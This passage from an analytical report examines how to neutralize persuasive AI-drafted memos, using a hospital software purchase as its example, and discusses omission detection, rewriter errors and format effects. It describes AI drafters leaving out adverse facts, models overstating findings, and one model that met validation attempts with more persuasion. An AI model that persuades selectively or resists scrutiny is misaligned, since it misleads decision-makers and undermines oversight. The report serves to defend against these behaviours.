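The most direct remedy is independent extraction. Someone who has not read the memo, whose topics would influence what they look for, goes through the same sources and lists the facts that bear on the decision. The rewriter then compares this list with the memo's claims and treats any fact found only on the independent list as a possible omission. At the hospital, a second AI system or a member of staff would need the trial records, the contract, the vendor's quote and any notes from other hospitals.

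Two extractors can also estimate how much they have both missed. Suppose one finds eight relevant facts, the other finds five, and four are on both lists. The second extractor found half of the first one's facts, so it has probably found about half of all the facts there are:

> 8 × 5 / 4 = 10

Together the two extractors list nine different facts, so about one is still missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It fails if both extractors tend to miss the same facts, as two copies of one model probably would. Their lists would then overlap heavily, and the method would underestimate how many facts are missing.

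The main difficulty is deciding which facts are relevant. Ten facts are easy to compare, but hundreds of documents could yield thousands, most of them useless to the director. Whoever trims that list is again choosing what the director sees. It would help if the extractor recorded how each fact could affect the decision and listed those most likely to change it first.

Once an independent list exists, the rewriter can report how much of it the document covers. The report could give a total, such as "This memo uses seven of ten relevant facts", or a count by side, such as "This memo uses all five favourable facts and two of the five adverse ones". The count by side is enough to take a careful reader from 89% back to 50%.

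Enke's reminder is the closest we have to evidence for such counts, and it removed only half the error. The students in the urn experiment knew how many balls the sender had drawn and still overestimated. So a count will probably help less than it should. It can also mislead, because a memo that used nine of the ten facts and left out only the contract terms would look excellent by that measure.

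At the hospital, there is little reason to give only the number of missing facts, because anyone who can count them already has a list, and printing it would take three lines. A count makes more sense when dozens of facts are omitted, but the director should still see the most serious ones in full.

### A list from the other side

The hospital could instead have another AI system argue against the purchase using the same sources. That system would look for problems such as the outages and the contract terms, which a neutral extractor might list among minor details. The rewriter can turn both documents into claim lists so that neither side benefits from livelier prose. Together, the memo and a thorough opposing list would contain all ten facts.

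The risk is false balance. Suppose the source pool held 15 favourable facts and five adverse ones. The doubling rule gives:

> 2¹⁵ × (1/2)⁵ = 1,024 to 1

If each side submits its five best facts, the director sees five against five and returns to an estimate of 50%, when the odds should be far from even. She would have been better off with a one-sided memo. Letting each side list everything it found reduces this problem, although an opponent can always pad its list with trivia.

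The rules for the opponent also matter. Fluet and Lanzi, in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model a court in which two opposed parties gather evidence and choose what to disclose. Without suitable safeguards, the court's decisions get worse when each party can also cross-examine the other to persuade the court that evidence has been withheld. The model is about litigants, so it is only suggestive for AI drafters. But the hospital would probably be wise to have the opponent produce the missing fact, with its source, and to give no weight to an unsupported suggestion that the memo omits something.

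An approach that takes less work is to have the drafter write again from the same sources with the opposite goal. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) used paired requests to find political slant that is hard to see in any single answer. They asked models to do the same thing for matched subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and had another model compare the two answers. In one pair, GPT-5.5 wrote a sweeping critique of Christianity but declined to write an equivalent one of Islam, offering narrower criticisms instead. The commercial models they tested scored between about 25% and 47%, where 100% means the comparing model found no difference in rhetorical treatment.

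For the hospital, the pair would be one memo written for a client who hopes to buy and another for a client who hopes to refuse. A fact that appears in only one memo is probably worth the director's attention. Phan and colleagues mostly scored tone, emphasis and double standards, so their results don't show how many omitted facts comparing the memos would recover. The director also needs control of the drafter, because the vendor's AI can't be relied on to argue the opposite case fairly.

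### Sampling the sources

When there are too many source documents for anyone to read, staff can check a random sample. Suppose the drafter used 200 documents, and 20 of them contain adverse facts that it left out. Someone who reads ten documents chosen at random has a 66% chance of finding at least one of the 20. If the only important omission is in the contract, the chance of finding it is ten in 200, or 5%. Random sampling is a reasonable test for widespread slant, but it will probably miss a single decisive fact, so the contract should be on a list of documents that someone always reads.

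A sample can also reveal a drafter's habits, though a single memo proves little. The earlier example of a memo with 14 favourable and six adverse facts from an evenly split pool of 200 gives odds of 256 to 1 under the doubling rule, but a drafter that picked 20 facts at random would include at least 14 favourable ones about one time in 20. If ten memos in a row lean the same way relative to their pools, luck is no longer a believable explanation. Farina and colleagues make the same point about selection in general, which they say can be established only with a record of how the sender chose or a pattern over many cases.

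The hospital could even choose facts at random instead of relying on the drafter's choice. It could print a few from the independent list beside the memo's own. In the urn experiment, readers judged three unselected balls with no significant average error. But facts about software, unlike the balls, are not all equally informative in advance. A random draw might give the director the payroll connection and the length of the training course but leave out the contract.

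### Can software spot a half-truth?

A detector that could tell from the memo alone that something is missing would be useful. Yi tested five language models on a similar task. The models received each public statement with a short description of its setting, but not the fact-checkers' evidence, and had to identify how the statement misled.

The models were good at predicting what readers would take from a statement, and between 84% and 97% of their answers fully matched the reference interpretation. They were much worse at recognizing omission, with F1 scores from 0.09 to 0.46. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.28. Nearly all the statements were misleading in some way, so the test shows little about how often the models would wrongly flag an honest memo.

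The low scores are not surprising, since nothing in the hospital memo indicates that two other hospitals have stopped using the software. A model might still predict that the memo should have covered the contract, because most software purchases involve one. This kind of detector could help the director find questions for her form, but it cannot determine whether the answers are bad.

Software has a better chance of detecting omissions when it can compare the text with a fuller source. Yi describes a 2026 dataset called MM-Misleading, which pairs news previews with the full articles. A method built on it compares what a reader would conclude from the preview with what the full article supports, and a gap suggests a misleading omission. For the hospital memo, the software would compare what a reader would conclude from the memo with what the source pool supports. Unlike matching lists of facts,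 this could ignore harmless omissions and flag one that changes the conclusion. But the software would have to judge how facts combine, and bias for or against the purchase could affect that judgment.

Adding more AI reviewers does not make up for missing evidence. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found that selected true fragments could lead AI agents to accept claims that the fragments did not establish. The agents supplied the missing links themselves and were often confident about them. Most of the errors remained when several agents took a majority vote or another agent reviewed the same evidence.

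Agents did make more accurate decisions when they were told whether any individual fragment directly supported the claim. A rewriter could use the same check on the memo's conclusions. The conclusion "Unfilled shifts fell because ward managers had more time to find cover" combines two facts, but no evidence shows that one caused the other. The check can expose a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, but it won't find evidence that someone left out.

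### When the drafter built the pool

Every remedy that compares the memo with its sources depends on those sources being reasonably complete. Increasingly, the AI system that writes a document also does the research for it. Suppose the hospital asked its AI system to look into the scheduling software and write a memo. The system finds the trial summary, the staff survey and the price list, but never opens the outage log or the contract.

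The source pool now holds seven facts, and the memo uses all of them. Its coverage is seven out of seven, and its selection score is perfect:

> 5/5 − 2/2 = 0

Neither an independent extractor working from the same folder nor an opponent finds anything missing. A random sample of the documents raises no concern, but the director still ends up at 89%.

Selection and omission can happen without any intent to deceive. A search for "benefits of nurse scheduling software" will return different pages from a search for "problems with nurse scheduling software", and the drafter has to decide when to stop looking. The people who supply the evidence also make selections. If the vendor chose which two wards joined the trial, some selection took place before any AI system was involved. The near-zero selection in JANUS doesn't rule out selection at these earlier stages, because its models were given their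 six facts and didn't have to find them.

The argument from silence also fails, because unraveling requires readers to know that the sender has the information, and a drafter that never looked at the outage log has nothing to disclose. Requiring the drafter to report everything it finds could even make matters worse, since a drafter with a goal would then have a reason not to look.

The hospital can separate the research from the writing. One system, or a person, gathers documents into a folder without knowing which outcome anyone prefers, and the drafter works from that folder. For a large purchase, two researchers could build separate folders and apply the overlap calculation to the documents they find. The drafter should also keep a record of its searches, including results it did not open, so that somebody can see what it didn't search for.

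Rules about sources are harder to game if the hospital sets them before the research starts. It can require the full contract, the complete outage log, and figures from all wards over the same months. It can also require calls to every nearby customer, not just the references the vendor suggests, because some facts are not in any document. For example, only the people who worked at two hospitals may know why those hospitals stopped using the software.

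## What errors and losses does normalization itself introduce?

After normalization, the operations director reads the rewriter's words instead of the drafter's. She cannot tell from the finished text whether the rewriter changed the tone, lost a fact or made a cautious result sound more certain. Even an accurate rewrite may remove something she needed, such as a warning at the top of the page.

Most of the evidence about such errors comes from studies of AI summaries. A careful rewriter would probably make fewer errors than these studies found, because a rewriter should keep every claim, while a summarizer has to leave things out. But both restate someone else's text in plainer words, so they can make similar errors.

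### Summaries that change the tone

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), Alessa, Somane and colleagues had six language models summarize Amazon product reviews and news interviews. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each source text and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the label changed in 26.42% of cases. The two newest models, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 27B, changed the tone of 45.9% and 41.9% of the interviews, compared with 21.9% to 26.2% for the other four.

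A change in sentiment label is not always an error. One reviewer praised a Samsung tablet at length, then complained about its storage and battery and said he was returning it. GPT-3.5's summary cut the praise to half a sentence, and the label went from neutral to negative. Since he was returning the tablet, the summary arguably captured his verdict.

The labels also contain errors. In a test on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it made independent errors at that rate on a review and its summary, the share of pairs in which it mislabelled at least one would be:

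> 1 − 0.92² = 0.15

That is close to the study's lowest rates, which were 14.5% to 16% for three of the models on product reviews. Many errors would affect a review and its summary alike and cancel out, but some of the apparent changes are probably noise.

A rewriter is meant to make some changes of tone. In the product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. The hospital wants that change if the positive tone came from words like "precious", but it is a mistake if the tone came from the facts. Changes from neutral to negative, which four of the models made in 7.3% to 8.6% of the interviews, are more worrying because they add slant to a text that had little.

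Alessa and colleagues also tested whether summaries favoured early material. They split each source into thirds and used software to measure how close in meaning each third was to the summary. In 10.12% of cases, the summary was noticeably closer to the first third than to the middle. Some of these may have been good summaries, because writers often put their main point first. But the hospital memo leaves the price and the training until last, so a rewriter that favours early material would strengthen the drafter's emphasis.

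A rewrite that wrongly changes a text's tone can affect what readers choose. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original. Alessa and colleagues told the paper's peer reviewers that people would also pay 4.5% more after reading a summary. The researchers had picked summaries in which the model wrongly made a neutral or negative review positive, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a typical summary does. The study also had no human-written summaries for comparison, so it's unclear whether a human rewriter would do better.

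The researchers tried 18 remedies, and none worked for every model and type of text. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gives these results for Llama 3 8B on product reviews:

| Remedy | Tone changed | Early material favoured |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Summarize the beginning, middle and end separately | 15.1% | 15.1% |
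| Keep the model's word choices about equally unpredictable throughout | 13.8% | 15.5% |
| Shuffle the source's sentences first | 21.2% | 11.5% |
| Make negative words less likely | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| Tell the model not to omit anything or change the sentiment | 15.2% | 22.9% |

All five methods made the summaries more similar to the source as a whole, but they also made the model favour early material more often. Making negative words less likely improved tone the most, but by less than one percentage point. A hospital should not use that method, because it could soften sentences that warn about outages or cost.

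### From "14 of 20 nurses" to "nurses"

A rewriter can also make a claim broader than the evidence without using a single loaded word. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three ways of doing this in 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles by ten models. Here is what each would look like in the hospital memo:

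| Change | Faithful claim | Broader claim |
|---|---|---|
| From a counted group to a whole category | Of the 20 nurses surveyed, 14 prefer the new software | Nurses prefer the new software |
| From past to present | During the trial, ward managers spent four hours a week on rosters | With the software, ward managers spend four hours a week on rosters |
| From description to advice | The vendor is offering 30% off the first year | The hospital should buy while the discount lasts |

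Broader claims are often shorter and plainer, so a rewriter could easily mistake them for better normalization. One trial report concluded that a procedure to restore blood flow "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with no conventional options left. DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option" for such patients.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared how often abstracts and their AI summaries contained a broad conclusion. The share was 26 to 73 percentage points higher in summaries by ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek, depending on the model and the instructions. For Anthropic's Claude models, the share did not differ significantly from that in the original abstracts. In a separate comparison using full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by medical experts.

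Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the overall odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's increase in broad conclusions over the original abstracts went from 26 to 67 percentage points, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4, so the hospital would have to test its instructions on the model it plans to use. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model's output less random, cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

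These figures count grammatical forms, so they may include broad statements that are justified. A change of tense may also matter much less than the loss of "14 of the 20". Nobody tested whether readers drew the wrong conclusions. Normalization should still be judged against the faithful version, because the director asked for the drafter's claims, not broader ones.

### Newer models still overstate

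More capable models still have this problem. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) studied how models report whether anyone has answered a research question. The models tended to make open questions sound partly studied and to overstate what related papers had established. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of 40 questions to be unstudied, yet stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. All six frontier systems had a gap between what they judged and what they stated plainly, ranging from 30 to 90 percentage points. Among 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones tended to judge more accurately but have larger gaps.

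The same models recognized most of their overstatements when asked to check the papers' full texts in a separate step. Zyskind then built a fixed answer from each model's judgement and these checks, instead of letting the model write its own. The share of answers in which GPT-6 Astra clearly reported that a question was open rose from 8% to 95%.

Answering questions about research is a different task from rewriting a memo, so the size of the gap may differ for memos. Still, the result is encouraging for fixed forms, because it suggests that a hospital could get a more accurate document by having a model answer narrow questions and assembling the answers than by telling the model to write carefully.

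### A rewriter with the drafter's habits

A model that rewrites a draft may miss persuasive framing if it comes from the same family as the model that wrote the draft. The two may have been trained on much of the same text and feedback, so wording that seemed neutral to one may seem neutral to the other. For example, if the drafting model tends to follow bad news with a reassurance such as "as with any new system", the rewriting model might keep the reassurance or even add another.

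A peer reviewer made a similar objection when Alessa and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a judge, comparing the practice to people proofreading their own writing. The researchers replied that they had chosen a different and more powerful model than the ones it judged, partly to avoid a model favouring its own output. Neither side measured how many blind spots the models shared. Choosing a rewriter from another company is an easy precaution, but companies train on overlapping public text, so it would probably reduce the problem without removing it.

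The rewriter also has to read the draft's persuasive wording. Alessa and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the tone of a text changed a model's decisions. A rewriter makes many small decisions, such as whether a sentence is a fact or an opinion and which claims belong together, and a memo full of praise could bias them in the drafter's favour. The rewriter has fewer of these decisions to make if the hospital sets rules in advance.

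### Checking the rewrite

The most useful check is probably whether each claim in the rewrite follows from the draft. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a paper on detecting AI errors, uses GPT-4.1 this way, comparing the claims in a summary with the source text. It also includes instructions for creating texts that a model might summarize incorrectly. In one example, the use of digital advisory tools rose by 12% among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region during one quarter, but a careless summary reports the 12% rise without the client group, region or period.

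A lenient checker might accept "Nurses prefer the new software" because most of the nurses in the survey preferred it. The checker's instructions should therefore require separate checks that the group, period, amount and degree of certainty match the original.

Someone must also check that each fact in the memo appears in the rewrite. If the rewriter drops the six hours of training, every remaining claim still follows from the memo, so checking only those claims would miss the omission. Ordinary software can do part of this check by listing every number in the memo, along with words like "may" and "around", and flagging any that are missing from the rewrite.

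The model that drafted a document is a poor choice to check it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes a study of management consultants who used a language model to recommend business decisions. When they tried to validate its output, it responded with more persuasion, including large amounts of data and analysis they had not requested. A separate checker that can answer only "follows", "does not follow" or "unclear" has little room to persuade. The hospital should also ignore a model's own estimate of how much bias it has removed, since simulated readers overestimated the benefit of milder headlines.

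Another check is to have two rewriters work independently and compare the results. If one writes that nurses prefer the software and the other that 14 of the 20 surveyed do, a member of staff can look up the sentence in the memo. This should be especially good at catching omissions. Claimify, the extraction method described earlier, loses about one in eight checkable details. If two such extractors made independent errors, the share of details missing from both lists would be:

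> 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64

However, the two lists probably don't lose details independently. If half of the details missing from each list are hard to capture in either, at least one detail in 16 would be missing from both, and comparing the lists would not reveal those omissions. There seems to be no experiment on how many errors such comparisons catch in practice.

All of these checks compare the rewrite with the draft, so a false claim copied accurately from the draft will pass all of them.

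### Keeping the original within reach

The director should be able to see the original memo, because any rewriter will sometimes make mistakes. But once she reads it, phrases like "five precious hours" and "a clear success" can influence her as if the memo had never been normalized. How much of that influence returns is unknown, but the earlier DISARM experiment suggests some could, since people whose screens marked the manipulative replies still moved slightly towards the chatbot's objective.

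The hospital can limit the damage by giving the comparison to someone with no part in the decision. It can also link each claim to the sentence it came from, so the director can check the training hours without reading the whole memo. If she wants to read everything, she could first write down a provisional decision and her reasons. If she then changes her mind, she should be able to name which fact the rewrite left out or distorted.

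### Emphasis that the reader needed

A rewriter removes some information that would have helped the reader. For example, an honest drafter might open with the five-year contract because they think it is the most important fact, and a shuffled claim list discards that judgement.

The hospital could restore this kind of prominence with its own rule, such as putting any claim about patient safety or an irreversible commitment first, whichever side it favours. No rule will cover every important fact, but this one would prevent a drafter from moving a discount to the top of the page.

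Degrees of confidence are also easy to lose. A drafter may distinguish between a price rise that is "almost certain", one that is "likely" and one that "may" happen. A rewriter who turns all three into "may" loses that information while sounding more cautious. Confidence may also be overstated before the rewriter sees the draft. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a language model interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. The study used one model and a small set of journals, but a memo also condenses a longer record, so the trial report may have contained doubts that are missing from both the memo and its rewrite.

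### When explaining beats stating

A claim list keeps facts but often drops the reasoning that connects them. This can happen when the rewriter splits a sentence at "because", or when the reasoning runs over several sentences. For example, a drafter might explain that an outage leaves a ward without a roster, that managers then have to phone round for staff, and that a night shift could start short of nurses. If the list keeps only "The software went down twice", the director might not work out these consequences herself.

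Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, tested whether this sort of explanation helps. They asked 98 people to judge whether 40 general-knowledge claims were true. After a first guess, participants could request advice, which came in one of eight styles. One claim was that the Great Wall of China is made of reinforced concrete. In the plain style, the advice was only the most relevant evidence, in this case that the builders mostly used stone or packed earth. The step-by-step advice began with the reasoning that walls built against swords and spears did not need the strength of concrete, and that the builders probably lived before modern machines.

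Five of the eight styles significantly improved accuracy, including step-by-step advice and plain facts. Step-by-step advice raised it by about 22 percentage points, but people took 11.7 seconds longer per claim than with plain facts. The paper reports the largest gain for step-by-step advice in one passage but for plain facts in another.

Advice that consisted of probing questions made people think harder and took them 18.3 seconds longer than plain facts, but it did not improve accuracy. People most liked a style that surrounded the evidence with distracting details, although its effect on accuracy was not significant. The hospital therefore shouldn't choose a format just because directors enjoy reading it.

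These results are only suggestive. Each style had just five claims, and every participant saw the same claims in the same style, so scores may differ between styles partly because some claims were easier. The researchers wrote most of the advice themselves. Because 65% of the claims were false, any style that made people suspicious could also raise their scores.

The study gives no strong reason to prefer explanations to plain facts for simple true-or-false questions, which one good fact can settle. For a purchase, the director has to combine many facts, so losing the reasoning might harm her decision more. The rewriter could keep a short explanation beneath the relevant claim and attribute it to the drafter. The drafter could then still persuade to some extent, but the director could see which sentences are evidence and which are argument.

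Normalization also affects how long a decision takes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, people decided fastest with plain facts and much more slowly after reading extremely persuasive explanations. A plain document might save the director some time, but someone has to run the checks and resolve the disagreements before she gets it. That delay is reasonable for a five-year contract but could be dangerous for an urgent warning about tonight's staffing.

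### Does a neutral format earn unearned trust?

A table or numbered list can look like the result of an impartial investigation even if it contains only a vendor's best arguments, so readers may scrutinize it less.

The closest evidence for this worry comes from the same experiment on AI explanations, in which 320 people made 20 predictions each, either about whether a student would pass a class or about whether someone earned more than a certain amount. With a neutral explanation, people followed the AI's prediction significantly more often than with the prediction alone, but they were no more accurate. An unplanned follow-up analysis suggests this is because much of the extra reliance came in cases where the AI was wrong.

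Extremely persuasive explanations did not significantly increase reliance. The researchers suggest that people may have found them unconvincing, in which case neutral text could increase reliance more than overtly persuasive text. But the significant result compares a neutral explanation with no explanation, so the extra reasons could be the cause rather than the neutral tone. All the explanations were in prose, and a form or claim list might have a different effect.

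Sabouri and colleagues found that people's confidence rose after every style of advice, including styles that did not improve accuracy. This suggests that almost any advice can make people feel surer, whether or not it looks neutral.

Other experiments are less worrying. When Brick and colleagues presented the same medical information as a table or as text, people trusted both equally. Conservatives did not trust opinion headlines more when the wording was milder, and readers trusted the neutral versions of the FEMA article no more than the original. On balance, a plain appearance alone probably does not add much trust, although none of these studies tested a one-sided document that had been normalized.

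The name of the process may be riskier than the format. If the hospital stamps each document "neutral" or "bias removed", the director could reasonably assume that somebody has looked for missing facts. A more honest label would describe what the rewriter did:

> We changed the wording and order of this memo. We did not verify its claims or look for facts that it leaves out.
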